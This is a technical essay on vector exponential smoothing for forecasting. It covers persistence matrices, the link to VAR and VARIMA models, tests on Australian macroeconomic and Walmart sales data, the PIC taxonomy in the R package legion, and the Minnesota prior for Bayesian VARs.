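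| Version | Forecast | Level | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local level | $\ell_{t-1}$ | $\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + A_\ell e_t$ | none |
| Local trend | $\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1}$ | $\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + A_\ell e_t$ | $b_t = b_{t-1} + A_b e_t$ |
| Damped trend | $\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1}$ | $\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + A_\ell e_t$ | $b_t = \Phi b_{t-1} + A_b e_t$ |

In the damped version, a matrix Φ replaces φ. If Φ has nonzero off-diagonal entries, growth in one series this quarter affects growth in another next quarter, regardless of the persistence matrix. Φ and $A_b$ cannot both be unrestricted, because some different pairs of matrices would then fit the data equally well. De Silva (2010), in *Forecasting Australian Macroeconomic variables, evaluating innovations state space approaches*, therefore requires one of the two to be diagonal.

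The forecaster decides how much the series share by choosing the form of the persistence matrix. tsmodels' *tsvets package* for the statistical language R offers four main forms, and the level, slope and seasonal indices can each have a different one.

| Form of $A_\ell$ | Meaning | Numbers to estimate for 20 products |
|---|---|---|
| Common | One α for every product | 1 |
| Grouped | One α for each group (here four groups) | 4 |
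| Diagonal | A separate α for each product | 20 |
| Full | Any product's error can correct any level | 400 |

A full matrix for the levels of mixers and their attachments, in that order, might be

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If mixer sales come in 10 units above forecast and attachment sales match their forecast, the mixer forecast rises by 4 and the attachment forecast by 2. The zero means attachment errors never change the mixer forecast. Unlike α, the off-diagonal entries depend on the units. If the company counted attachments in boxes of ten, the 0.2 would be 0.02. So the limits of −1 and 1 that tsmodels sets on these entries make sense only for series on a similar scale, or after taking logarithms.

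### The model as a vector autoregression

Smoothing and VARs look like different kinds of model, but the local level model is a VAR with infinitely many lags. Replacing $e_t$ by $y_t - \ell_{t-1}$ in the level equation gives

$$\ell_t = (I-A)\,\ell_{t-1} + A\,y_t .$$

Doing the same for $\ell_{t-1}$, then for $\ell_{t-2}$ and so on, leaves only past observations:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = \ell_t = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} (I-A)^{j-1}A\; y_{t+1-j}.$$

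The coefficient matrix at lag $j$ is $(I-A)^{j-1}A$. For the mixers and attachments, the attachment forecast has these weights:

| Lag in months | Weight on mixer sales | Weight on attachment sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.210 |
| 3 | −0.006 | 0.147 |
| 4 | −0.033 | 0.103 |
| 5 | −0.040 | 0.072 |

Over all lags, the weights on attachment sales add up to one and the weights on mixer sales add up to zero. The attachment forecast therefore responds to recent changes in mixer sales, but not to how many mixers the company usually sells. An ordinary VAR has no such restriction, so the 12-lag VAR for 20 products needs 4,800 lag coefficients, against 400 entries in a full $A$. (With $A = I$, only the first lag remains and every series is a random walk.)

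With a common α, the lag-$j$ matrix is $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{j-1}I$, so the weights on other series are zero at every lag. Kettle sales can therefore improve the toaster forecast only by improving the estimate of α.

With ten years of data, using common values of α helps little. If a product's true α is 0.3, the estimate from its own data has a standard error of about 0.065, and an error of that size raises the squared error of one-month forecasts by less than 1 per cent. Common values did help with the telephone series, which had as few as 23 months of data.

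### Invertibility

The sum over past observations makes sense only if the weights fade, which they do when every eigenvalue of $I - A$ is smaller than one in absolute value. This is the invertibility condition. For a single series, it means that α lies between 0 and 2. For the models with trend or seasonality, the condition applies to $F - AH$ instead.

With a full matrix, harmless-looking entries can break it. If two products each have 0.3 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, $I - A$ has eigenvalues of 0.2 and 1.2. The gap $d_t$ between their levels then follows

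$$d_t = 1.2\,d_{t-1} - 0.2\,(y_{1,t} - y_{2,t}),$$

so the weight on old observations grows by 20 per cent a month, and a small mistake in the starting levels eventually ruins the forecasts. Both de Silva and tsmodels impose the condition while searching for the best parameters.

### Harvey's homogeneous model

Jones extended exponential smoothing to several series in 1966. Forty years later, De Gooijer and Hyndman still found remarkably little work on multivariate versions, as Poloni and Sbrana (2014) recall in *A note on forecasting demand using the multivariate exponential smoothing framework*. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimation. Another reason may be that the joint model gives the same forecasts as separate models in one important case, which Harvey described in 1986.

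It is easiest to see in a model with two kinds of shock. Permanent shocks, with covariance matrix $\Sigma_P$, move the levels, and passing noise, with covariance matrix $\Sigma_N$, affects only the current month's sales. Poloni and Sbrana derive the smoothing weights from the ratio $Q = \Sigma_P\Sigma_N^{-1}$. In terms of the persistence matrix, their result is

$$A = \tfrac12\left[(Q^2+4Q)^{1/2} - Q\right].$$

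Harvey's homogeneous model has $\Sigma_P = q\,\Sigma_N$. The permanent shocks then have the same correlations between products as the noise, and $A$ reduces to $\alpha I$. A ratio $q$ of 0.13 gives α = 0.3 for every product. Any total or weighted average of the products also follows simple smoothing with this α, so forecasting total sales directly gives the same result as adding up the product forecasts. tsmodels uses this property to obtain the model for a total in closed form.

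The noise and the permanent shocks must have the same correlations across products, in addition to each product having the same ratio $q$. Suppose kettles and toasters both have a ratio of 0.13 and independent noise, but their permanent shocks have a correlation of 0.8. Smoothed separately, both still have α = 0.3. The best joint model has a smoothing matrix with 0.26 on the diagonal and 0.12 off it, because an unexpected change in kettle sales is evidence that demand for toasters has shifted as well.

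Using that sign lowers the squared error of one-month forecasts by only 2.6 per cent. With 20 such products instead of two, the reduction is 8.6 per cent. These figures assume that $A$ is known. Estimating all 400 entries freely from 120 months would add roughly 17 per cent to the squared error (20 coefficients per product, divided by 120), about twice the gain. For two products the extra entries add less than 1 per cent, so a full matrix still improves the forecasts. The calculation covers only one set of shocks, and real leads and lags could be stronger, but it suggests reserving full matrices for small groups of series.

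### The link to vector ARIMA models

Taking differences of the local level model gives

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = e_t - (I-A)\,e_{t-1},$$

so each month's change depends on this month's errors and last month's. This is a small member of the vector ARIMA family, whose models combine lags of the series, differencing, and lags of the errors (the moving-average terms). The local trend model needs two differences and two lags of the errors. The damped trend needs one lag of the series, one difference and two lags of the errors, or VARIMA(1,1,2) in the usual notation. (tsmodels gives VARIMA(1,2,2), but one difference is enough if the trend is damped.) As de Silva (2008) points out in *Vector Exponential Smoothing*, both families have just one source of error per series, whereas Harvey's structural models have several.

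A VAR has no moving-average terms and can approximate them only with many lags. Chan, Eisenstat and Koop (2014), in *Large Bayesian VARMAs*, cite evidence that including the terms can improve macroeconomic forecasts. They explain that economists rarely include them because different sets of coefficients can describe the same process and because the models are so large. A model with 12 variables and four autoregressive and four moving-average lags has 1,242 parameters. The likelihood can also be so flat that its maximum is hard to find. They cite simulations with ten variables and 150 observations in which a method designed for large systems failed to converge between 79 and 97 per cent of the time.

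Vector smoothing avoids much of this trouble by fixing the form of the model in advance. A local level model for 12 variables has 234 parameters even with full persistence and error covariance matrices, and 25 with a common α and uncorrelated errors. The drawback is that the data have to behave roughly as the chosen components do.

### Exchange rates and the US database

To illustrate how their model works, De Silva and colleagues used the Australian dollar's exchange rates against the pound and the US dollar. News about the Australian economy moves both rates at once, so their errors should be correlated. Lagged effects are less likely, because traders who noticed one rate following the other would trade on the pattern until it disappeared. The random walk is also hard to beat when forecasting exchange rates, so this example is unlikely to show better point forecasts.

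The larger experiment used series from a large US macroeconomic database to compare the model with standard single-series and multivariate methods, including VARs. De Silva later described the vector model's forecasts in this experiment as relatively accurate. Series from such a database share a business cycle and respond to one another over months or quarters, so a full persistence matrix has more relationships to capture than it does with exchange rates.

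### The Australian test

De Silva then tested forecasts of four quarterly Australian series: real output per head, inflation, the 90-day interest rate and a measure of unemployment based on hours worked. The vector models and the VAR also used US output per head, a US interest rate, Australia's terms of trade and its trade-weighted exchange rate, making eight series in all. The first fit used data from 1986 to 2005, and each later fit added a quarter until the data ended at the close of 2009. This gave 16 forecasts one quarter ahead for each variable, but only nine forecasts eight quarters ahead.

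Besides the local level, local trend and damped trend, de Silva tried a new variant, which adds to each level a transitory part that fades away:

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + c_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + A_\ell e_t, \qquad c_t = \Phi_1 c_{t-1} + \Phi_2 c_{t-2} + A_c e_t .$$

The level holds the lasting changes, and the transitory part $c_t$ can follow something like a business cycle. Similarly, *A multivariate innovations state space Beveridge Nelson decomposition* (de Silva, Hyndman and Snyder, 2009) splits the output of Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom into permanent and temporary components.

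For each forecast, de Silva ranked the methods from 1 (most accurate) to 5. The table gives the average ranks, so a method no better or worse than the rest would score about 3.

| Quarters ahead | Naive | Smoothing each series alone | Vector smoothing chosen by AIC | Vector damped trend | Vector level plus two-lag transitory part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.02 | 3.69 | 3.10 |
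| 2 | 2.84 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 3.55 | 2.89 |
| 3–4 | 2.93 | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.67 | 2.78 |
| 5–6 | 3.22 | 2.87 | 2.97 | 3.60 | 2.35 |
| 7–8 | 2.95 | 2.84 | 3.14 | 3.68 | 2.39 |

For forecasts one quarter out, repeating the latest value ranked best. From five quarters on, the transitory variant was well ahead, and de Silva recommends it for that reason. It also had the lowest average errors for most variables, though not for interest rates.

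However, de Silva singled out this variant after comparing versions with one, two and three lags on the same forecasts. This gives it an advantage over methods whose form was selected by AIC using only the estimation data. The vector model selected by AIC better indicates what a forecaster could have achieved at the time, and it ranked behind smoothing each series separately at every horizon.

This comparison comes close to isolating lagged effects between series. De Silva assumed uncorrelated errors and gave the series no common parameters, so the vector models differed from smoothing each series separately mainly in their off-diagonal entries and the extra series those entries brought in. On average, including these entries did not improve the forecasts.

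The vector damped trend gave the best forecast of the five methods 32 per cent of the time at seven to eight quarters, yet it had the worst average rank. Its rank must have averaged about 4.9 when it was not first, so it was nearly always last in those cases. De Silva judged it a relatively good performer, but a forecaster who wants to avoid large misses would surely disagree.

Vector smoothing did better than the VAR. In a comparison that replaced the naive forecast and the damped trend with a VAR and single-series ARIMA models, the transitory variant and the VAR each came first 32 per cent of the time at five to six quarters. At seven to eight quarters, the variant came first 41 per cent of the time and the VAR 25 per cent. Having fewer parameters does not explain this, because with eight series the variant's matrices have 200 free entries, exactly as many as the coefficients in a VAR with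 three lags, the most de Silva allowed. Perhaps a level plus a fading cycle described these series better. The VAR was estimated without a prior, so the result is not evidence against Bayesian VARs.

Nine forecasts provide very little evidence about any of this. Even if they were independent, a method no better than its rival would be more accurate in at least seven of the nine about 9 per cent of the time. They are far from independent, because consecutive eight-quarter forecasts share seven of their eight quarters, and the hold-out period contains only two separate eight-quarter periods. All nine target dates fall between the end of 2007 and the end of 2009, during the global financial crisis, which affected all four variables at once. A method that suited those two years would rank well in every row for the longer horizons. Average ranks also leave out the size of the errors, so a method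 gets the same credit for being slightly more accurate as for being much more accurate.

### Estimating the model

No formula gives the best persistence matrix, so a program has to search for it, running through all the data to compute the likelihood of each candidate. A full error covariance matrix adds to the work, and tsmodels offers cheaper choices: a diagonal matrix with 20 variances, an equicorrelated one that adds a single correlation for all pairs, and a shrunken one that mixes the sample covariances with a multiple of the identity matrix. (With 20 series the single correlation cannot be below −0.053, so it is no use for products that take sales from one another.)

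De Silva used the diagonal matrix, which is the fastest to estimate. But it makes intervals for total sales too narrow when errors are positively correlated, and it can waste information about a common α. If each pair of the 20 products has an error correlation of 0.5 and the variances are similar, the standard error of α is about 0.035 with a diagonal matrix. With the correct full matrix it would be 0.015, the same as for independent errors, because the likelihood can recombine the products into 20 uncorrelated series with the same α.

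A simple model takes little time to fit. tsmodels took 0.6 seconds to fit one to 369 months of newsagents' turnover in eight Australian regions, with a common α (estimated at 0.72), a separate γ for each region and a diagonal covariance matrix. The program counts 121 parameters, but 112 are starting values that it approximates by a rule beforehand, so it has few to search over. Choosing among models takes longer. In *ves()*, the guide to a function in the R package legion, an automatic search took 28 seconds for two simulated series of 100 months and chose a damped trend, although the series were straight lines plus noise.

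Poloni and Sbrana avoid the large search by splitting it into many small ones. Their method works for the local level model. The forecaster fits a moving-average model with one lag to the month-to-month changes in each product, then to the changes in the sum of each pair of products. For 20 products this means 210 fits, which can run in parallel. If the fitted models imply that the changes have a variance of 100 for kettles, 64 for toasters and 224 for the two combined, the covariance between the changes in kettles and toasters must be (224 − 100 − 64)/2 = 30. The same subtraction gives the covariances between one month's changes and the next month's. A closed-form formula then converts these variances and covariances into the persistence matrix and the error covariances.

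In simulations with two series of 200 observations, this took about 1.5 seconds, against a minute for maximum likelihood. With three series of 1,000 observations, it took 13 seconds against about nine minutes. The gap should widen with more series, because each step of the full search takes time proportional to the cube of the number of series. The new estimates of the smoothing weights were also closer to the true values in all 12 settings, probably in part because the method uses the assumption that permanent shocks and noise are uncorrelated. In the two models where Poloni and Sbrana compared forecasts, both methods were almost equally accurate, and nearly as accurate as forecasts using the true parameters, so the benefit is mostly speed.

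The simulations included at most three series, and with 20 series the estimates from separately fitted pairs may not combine into a valid covariance matrix. The method also does not handle trends, for which there are no closed formulas. It suits inflation forecasting because price components often have no steady trend once they are expressed as rates of change. Sbrana, Silvestrini and Venditti (2017), in *Short-term inflation forecasting*, applied it to the components of euro-area inflation and found that its forecasts compared well with those of other single-series and multivariate models and of professional forecasters.

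## Walmart department sales: choosing which parameters, starting values and components to share

De Silva's persistence matrices let an error in one series change the forecast of another, but on the Australian data this did not help on average. The model in Svetunkov, Chen and Boylan's *A new taxonomy for vector exponential smoothing and its application to seasonal time series* (2023) has almost no effects between series. Instead, it lets the forecaster choose which parameters, starting values and components the series share. It is intended for companies that sell many similar products but have only a few years of data on each.

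### The PIC classification

PIC stands for parameters, initial values and components. For each of the three, the forecaster separately chooses which parts the series share and writes the choice in letters: L for level, T for trend, S for seasonality, D for the damping factor φ, and N for nothing.

| Position in PIC( , ) | What the series can share | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α, β, γ and φ | L, T, S, D or N |
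| Initial values | The starting level, slope and seasonal indices | L, T, S or N |
| Components | The level, slope and seasonal indices at every date | L, T, S or N |

PIC(LS,S,N) therefore means that all series have the same α and γ and start from the same seasonal indices. The N in the last position means that they share no component, so each series has its own level throughout and its own seasonal indices from the first update onwards.

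PIC(N,N,N) gives every series its own model, and PIC(LTDS,LTS,LTS) makes everything common. Chen and colleagues remark that academic work had concentrated on these two extremes. Some older methods fall in between. Holt's method with common smoothing parameters, as in the telephone study, is PIC(LT,N,N), and the family seasonal model of Ouwehand and colleagues is PIC(S,S,S). The notation has no letter for a full persistence matrix, because that matrix describes how series affect one another and not what they share.

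### The model in logarithms

Stores and products differ in size, so a shared seasonal index makes more sense as a percentage than as an amount. For this reason, *vets()*, Svetunkov's guide to the function that fits these models, recommends multiplicative models whenever series share starting values or components.

The function fits a multiplicative model by taking logarithms of sales and then using additive smoothing. For PIC(LS,S,N) without a trend, the equations for series $i$ are

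$$\log y_{i,t} = \ell_{i,t-1} + s_{i,t-12} + \varepsilon_{i,t},$$
$$\ell_{i,t} = \ell_{i,t-1} + \alpha\,\varepsilon_{i,t}, \qquad s_{i,t} = s_{i,t-12} + \gamma\,\varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

All the series share α, γ and the twelve starting values of $s$. A seasonal index of 0.336 in logarithms multiplies sales by 1.40. Given the estimated parameters and starting values, each series' point forecasts depend only on its own past. The errors may still be correlated across series, and by default the function estimates a full covariance matrix for them.

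Because the model uses logarithms and zero has no logarithm, it does not suit products that sell nothing in some months. Converting a forecast back from logarithms also gives the median of future sales, not the mean. If the errors have a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the mean is about 2 per cent higher than the median. That difference is small for one product, but it does not cancel out when a company adds up forecasts for a whole warehouse.

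### Starting together or staying together

With a common seasonal component, PIC(LS,S,S), the seasonal equation loses its subscript as well:

$$s_t = s_{t-12} + \gamma \sum_i \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

(The code, Svetunkov's *R/vets.R* (2021), applies γ to the sum of the errors. With ten series, a γ of 0.03 therefore has the same effect as 0.3 applied to their average.)

Suppose kettles and waffle irons both start with a December index of 1.40, but their true indices are 1.225 and 1.60. To isolate the seasonal part, assume the levels are known and there is no random noise. If γ = 0.3 and each product updates its own index after the shared start, the model closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap (in logarithms) between each index and its true value every December.

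| December | Kettles, own index | Waffle irons, own index | Shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2nd | 1.35 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| 3rd | 1.31 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 6th | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

Waffle iron sales exceed their forecast by the same proportion as kettle sales fall short of theirs, so the errors cancel and the shared component never changes. The waffle iron forecast is therefore 12.5 per cent too low and the kettle forecast 14 per cent too high every December, no matter how many years of data the model is given.

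When products share starting indices, the group's influence fades over time. After $r$ years, the shared starting value has a weight of $(1-\gamma)^r$ in a product's index, which for γ = 0.1 is 81 per cent after two years and 35 per cent after ten. A product's index therefore depends mostly on the group when its history is short and mostly on its own sales when its history is long. This resembles partial pooling, except that with a common γ the group's influence fades at the same rate for every product, however noisy its sales are.

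If the products have the same seasonal pattern, separate indices make forecasts less accurate because each index picks up noise from its own product. With γ = 0.1, this raises the typical one-month forecast error by at most 2.6 per cent. The increase is even smaller if the pattern is stable and the estimated γ is near zero. (At γ = 0 no index ever changes, and PIC(LS,S,N) and PIC(LS,S,S) are the same model.) The error added by wrongly sharing the component has no such limit, since it grows with the difference between the products' seasonal patterns.

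The simulations in the 2023 paper gave similar results. In a commentary on the article by Chen and colleagues, the econometrician Malvina Marchese notes that the most restrictive models did badly when each simulated series had its own parameters. This was mainly because of the common seasonal component. Models with common smoothing parameters and common starting indices tended to do better when they let the indices evolve separately, even though those restrictions were also false for the simulated data. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that common components can be too restrictive to use safely across different processes.

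### Choosing the restrictions by information criterion

A seasonal model without a trend allows 36 combinations of restrictions. The R package that contains these functions, legion, has an automatic search that fits only some of these combinations. According to the release notes in legion (2025), the search starts with a model that assumes uncorrelated errors, then chooses restrictions on initial values, then on parameters, then on components. Because it chooses these in steps, the search can miss the best combination.

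By default the function compares models by the AICc, a version of the AIC with a heavier penalty in small samples. In the code, for $m$ series and $T$ months,

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + \frac{2kT}{T - k_s/m - m - 1},$$

where $k_s$ is the number of smoothing parameters and starting values, and $k$ also includes the variances and covariances of the errors. The function chooses the model with the lowest AICc. For ten seasonal series without a trend, with a full covariance matrix, the penalties come out as follows.

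| Restriction | Smoothing parameters and starting values | Penalty, 51 months | Penalty, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIC(N,N,N) | 140 | 765 | infinite |
| PIC(LS,N,N) | 122 | 649 | 10,620 |
| PIC(LS,S,N) | 23 | 211 | 350 |
| PIC(LS,S,S) | 23 | 211 | 350 |

Nearly all of the reduction in the number of values to estimate comes from sharing the starting seasonal indices. This cuts the number of indices from 110 to 11, while sharing the smoothing parameters removes only 18 values.

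With two-year histories, the denominator for PIC(N,N,N) is zero or negative once a group has nine or more series. The code then sets the AICc to infinity, which rules out that model however different the series look. If the function selects common starting indices for ten products with 24 months of data each, the selection therefore mostly reflects the lack of data and is not evidence that the products have similar seasonality.

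PIC(LS,S,N) and PIC(LS,S,S) have the same number of parameters, so the criterion penalises them equally and the choice between them depends only on fit. A common component does not reduce the penalty, even though it looks like a stronger restriction.

### Sixty-nine Walmart series

The test on real data used daily Walmart sales from M5, a forecasting competition. Chen and colleagues added up each department's sales in each store by month, which removed the zeros and left 70 series of 63 months (seven departments in ten stores). To check for trend and seasonality, they ran an automatic selection of smoothing models on each series separately. Only two series seemed to have a trend, and it was weak in both, so they treated all 70 as trendless. The results therefore provide no evidence about sharing slopes or damping.

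Each group consisted of one department's series from different stores, with seasonal and non-seasonal series kept apart.

| Department | Seasonal series | Non-seasonal series |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbies 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Hobbies 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Household 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Household 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Foods 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Foods 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Foods 3 | 9 | 1 (left out) |

The single non-seasonal series from Foods 3 had nothing to share with, which left 69 series in 11 groups.

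It seems unlikely that Foods 3 is seasonal in nine stores but not in the tenth. Selecting a model for one series at a time can easily miss weak seasonality, because the seasonal terms must improve the fit enough to justify 11 extra starting values. Sharing should solve this problem, so the tenth store might have gained the most from the group's seasonal indices.

Chen and colleagues held out the last 12 months and estimated the models twice, once on all 51 earlier months and once on only the latest 24 of those. They compared the joint models with separate exponential smoothing models without a trend. Each figure is the median, across series, of a model's mean absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast, which repeats the last observed month.

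| History | Model | All 69 series | 57 seasonal | 12 non-seasonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 months | Separate | 0.957 | 0.924 | 1.015 |
| 51 months | Joint | 0.934 | 0.888 | 1.029 |
| 24 months | Separate | 1.000 | 1.003 | 0.997 |
| 24 months | Joint | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

The joint models were more accurate in every comparison except for non-seasonal series with long histories, where separate models did slightly better and the naive forecast beat both. Other error measures gave very similar results. But the median of 12 series depends on the middle two, so differences of 0.014 and 0.023 in the last column are weak evidence in either direction.

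Sharing lowered the median error for the seasonal series by 3.9 per cent with 51 months of data and by only 2.9 per cent with 24. Chen and colleagues had expected sharing to help more when histories were short and read the results as confirming this, but these figures don't really support that reading. Going from 24 to 51 months had a much larger effect, lowering the median error of the separate models by 7.9 per cent.

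Sharing may have helped so little on two-year histories because the noise was correlated across stores. All the series in a group come from the same department of the same chain, so a promotion or a late cold spell could affect many stores in the same month, and averaging over stores would not remove that effect. In the earlier calculation for ten products with two years of data, pooled indices reduced the forecast error by 14 per cent when the noise was independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the same formula gives a reduction of about 6 per cent.

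Some of the measured gain may also be unrelated to sharing, because the separate models came from a different R package and used sales rather than their logarithms. Fitting PIC(N,N,N) with the same program would have given a cleaner benchmark. All the forecasts started from the same point, so every result depends on the same 12 months.

The automatic selection made these choices for the 11 groups:

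| Restriction | In words | Seasonal groups | Non-seasonal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIC(N,N,N) | Nothing shared | 0 | 1 |
| PIC(L,N,N) | Common α | 0 | 1 |
| PIC(L,L,N) | Common α and starting level | 0 | 2 |
| PIC(LS,S,N) | Common α, γ and starting indices | 6 | 0 |
| PIC(LS,S,S) | The same, with a common seasonal component | 1 | 0 |

Six of the seven seasonal groups ended up with PIC(LS,S,N). A common component would have had the same penalty, so separately evolving indices must have fitted these six groups at least as well. This is weak evidence of real differences between stores if γ was close to zero, because the two models would then have been nearly identical. Chen and colleagues do not report γ. PIC(LS,S,N) is also the function's default for models without a trend, so a forecaster who skipped the selection would have used the same restrictions for those six groups.

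The common starting levels are harder to defend because they imply that every store in the group began with the same sales. If the stores differ in size, the first few forecasts will have large errors, and the estimated α may be too high because a high α corrects the levels quickly. In January 2023 Svetunkov stopped the automatic function from considering common starting levels, which the release notes describe as impractical. The current version can therefore no longer select the model that the earlier version chose for two of the four non-seasonal groups.

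### Intervals six times as wide

Chen and colleagues also checked 95 per cent prediction intervals. Width is relative to that of the separate models with long histories.

| History | Model | Coverage | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 months | Separate | 93.7% | 1.000 |
| 51 months | Joint | 94.7% | 0.984 |
| 24 months | Separate | 88.6% | 0.918 |
| 24 months | Joint | 97.0% | 5.661 |

With long histories, the joint models had slightly better coverage and slightly narrower intervals, although one percentage point of coverage is only about eight of the 828 held-out values.

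With short histories, the separate intervals missed about 94 values, when they should have missed about 41. The joint intervals missed about 25, but they were 6.2 times as wide. Suppose the separate model predicts sales of 822 to 1,217 units for a department that normally sells 1,000. With a model in logarithms, an interval 6.2 times as wide would run from about 358 to 2,792 units, which is too wide to be of much use to a store manager.

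A few series probably had enormous intervals, while the rest had fairly ordinary ones. If every interval had become six times as wide, almost no values should have fallen outside, but 3 per cent still did.

A programming error may have caused part of the width. To allow for estimated parameters, the package divides the sum of squared errors by the degrees of freedom, which the package guide *ves()* defines as the number of months minus the number of parameters per series. For ten series and PIC(LS,S,N), this is 24 − 2.3 = 21.7, and the correction widens the intervals by only 5 per cent. But the release notes for legion 0.2.1, from February 2025, list a fix to the number of degrees of freedom in the prediction intervals, made after the Walmart test. The notes do not describe the error. The program may have subtracted all 23 parameters, which would leave one degree of freedom. An interval based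 on Student's *t* distribution would then be more than six times too wide, even before any change in the estimated variance. Until someone repeats the test with the corrected program, the published widths are not a reliable guide to how the method performs on short histories.

### Which series belong in a group

The PIC classification describes what a group of series can share, but not how to form the group. Stefan de Kok, co-founder of the supply chain company Wahupa, made this point in another commentary on the article. In his experience, how a company segments its data often affects accuracy more than anything else in this kind of forecasting. He also argues that one grouping may not be enough. Trends may be similar within a brand, while seasonality depends on the type of product and the latitude of the store, and the effect of promotions depends on the customer and the country. De Kok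 proposes adding an S for "segment" to make PICS.

The journal printed no reply, but earlier work by Chen and Boylan, two of the three authors, answers part of the objection. They had helped develop the K-means method for grouping products by their seasonal indices, which Boylan and colleagues recommend to companies that have no grouping of their own. On the lighting company's data, the choice of groups made little difference to forecasts one month ahead. The K-means method deals only with seasonality, however, and produces a single set of groups.

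De Kok's point about needing several groupings at once still applies. In legion, a restriction applies to all the series in the model or to none, so a forecaster can't share γ across all lamps and the starting indices only among garden lamps. The tsvets package comes closer because it can estimate one smoothing parameter per group inside a larger model.

Grouping was unusually easy in the Walmart test because the series in each group came from the same department in different stores, so they covered much the same goods. A company that has to group different products will probably have less similar series, which makes common starting indices less accurate and a common component riskier.

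In principle, a forecaster could also use the information criterion to choose the groups, by fitting several groupings, adding up the AICc values of the groups in each and keeping the grouping with the lowest total. This works as long as errors in different groups are independent. But there are 115,975 ways to divide ten series into groups, so only a few candidates are practical. The total penalty also depends on group size, because larger groups mean more covariances but fewer sets of starting indices. With 24 months of data and PIC(LS,S,N), the total penalty for ten series is 350 in a single group, 220 in two groups of five and 320 in five pairs.

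### The current state of the legion package

legion is still available, and its authors still maintain it. CRAN (2025), the main public library of R packages, had moved it to the archive before Svetunkov resubmitted it in February 2025. CRAN's *legion* page still offers that release, version 0.2.1, which includes the corrected intervals. A newer development version by Svetunkov and Pritularga (2025), *Forecasting Using Multivariate Models*, passed its automatic checks in November 2026, though the latest change, made in October, concerned only the computers that run those checks.

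Since 2023, the package has been able to fit a seasonal model to a single year of data. This would not work with only one series, because a high December could be seasonal or noise. With ten series, a high December in all of them is better evidence of a seasonal pattern, unless a one-off event affected them all.

OpenForecast's *Forecasting Using Multivariate Models* (2025), the manual for the development version, describes a new choice between two ways of setting the starting values. The program can search for them together with the smoothing parameters, or it can use backcasting, which obtains them by running the model backwards through the data. For ten seasonal series with nothing shared, backcasting reduces the search from 140 numbers to 20 smoothing parameters, which should make large groups faster to fit. With short histories, each series would still have only one or two observations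 of each month, so common starting indices would still help reduce noise.

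## Economic forecasts at the Minneapolis Fed, 1980 to 1985: the random-walk prior

The VAR in de Silva's Australian test had no prior. About thirty years earlier, Robert Litterman had tried the same kind of VAR as a graduate student working at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. It "worked terribly", he told Clement (2019) in *Robert Litterman interview*, and a random walk, which needs no estimation, did better. His adviser Christopher Sims, who had introduced VARs to economics, suggested adding a Bayesian prior centred on the random walk. Economists now call this the Minnesota prior.

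### Large models and judgement

Economic forecasters at the time relied on models with hundreds of equations. The forecasts often made no sense, so economists added what Litterman calls fudge factors until the output looked reasonable. The adjustments may well have made the forecasts more accurate, but outsiders could not tell how much of the accuracy came from the model, because commercial forecasting firms never published their unadjusted forecasts.

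A VAR needs no such adjustments, but without a prior it forecast badly. *VAR Priors*, by Ramos, cites a 1979 study by Ray Fair in which unrestricted VARs produced errors up to four times as large as those of conventional models. More data series would not have solved the problem. Litterman (1986) points out in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* that economic forecasters are mostly trying to predict business cycles, and even a huge database covers only a few of them.

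The usual remedy was to keep a few predictors and drop the rest. Litterman objected that this treats a kept predictor's coefficient as completely unknown and a dropped predictor's coefficient as known to be exactly zero, with nothing in between. He compared the approaches in a simulation with six predictors, drawing their true coefficients from normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The predictors explained 27 per cent of the variation in the outcome. The figures are the total squared error of the six estimated coefficients, counting a dropped predictor's estimate as zero.

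| Method | 13 observations | 31 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, first predictor only | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Least squares, first two predictors | 1.09 | 0.56 |
| Least squares, predictors chosen by significance tests | 1.87 | 0.69 |
| Least squares, all six | 4.23 | 1.02 |
| Bayesian, all six, correct prior | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Bayesian, all six, prior standard deviations doubled | 0.81 | 0.52 |

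Setting all six coefficients to zero would give an expected error of 1.49, so with 13 observations, least squares on all six predictors was nearly three times worse than ignoring them. The correct prior has an unfair advantage because it is the distribution that generated the coefficients, but the prior with doubled standard deviations also beat every version of least squares. When the data were more informative, with 31 observations and predictors that explained 97 per cent of the variation, least squares on all six did as well as the correct prior.

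### The Minnesota prior

Write $\phi_{ij,l}$ for the coefficient on lag $l$ of series $j$ in the equation for series $i$. The prior treats all these coefficients as independent and normal, with means

$$E(\phi_{ij,l}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i=j \text{ and } l=1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and standard deviations

$$\text{sd}(\phi_{ij,l}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\lambda}{l} & \text{if } i=j,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\lambda\,\theta\,\sigma_i}{l\,\sigma_j} & \text{if } i\neq j.\end{cases}$$

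When the coefficients equal their prior means, each equation is a random walk. The constant has a flat prior, so the data alone determine it and the random walk can have any drift.

The overall tightness λ controls how far the data can move the estimates from the random walk. As λ approaches zero, the forecasts become those of a random walk with drift, and when λ is very large the estimates are close to least squares.

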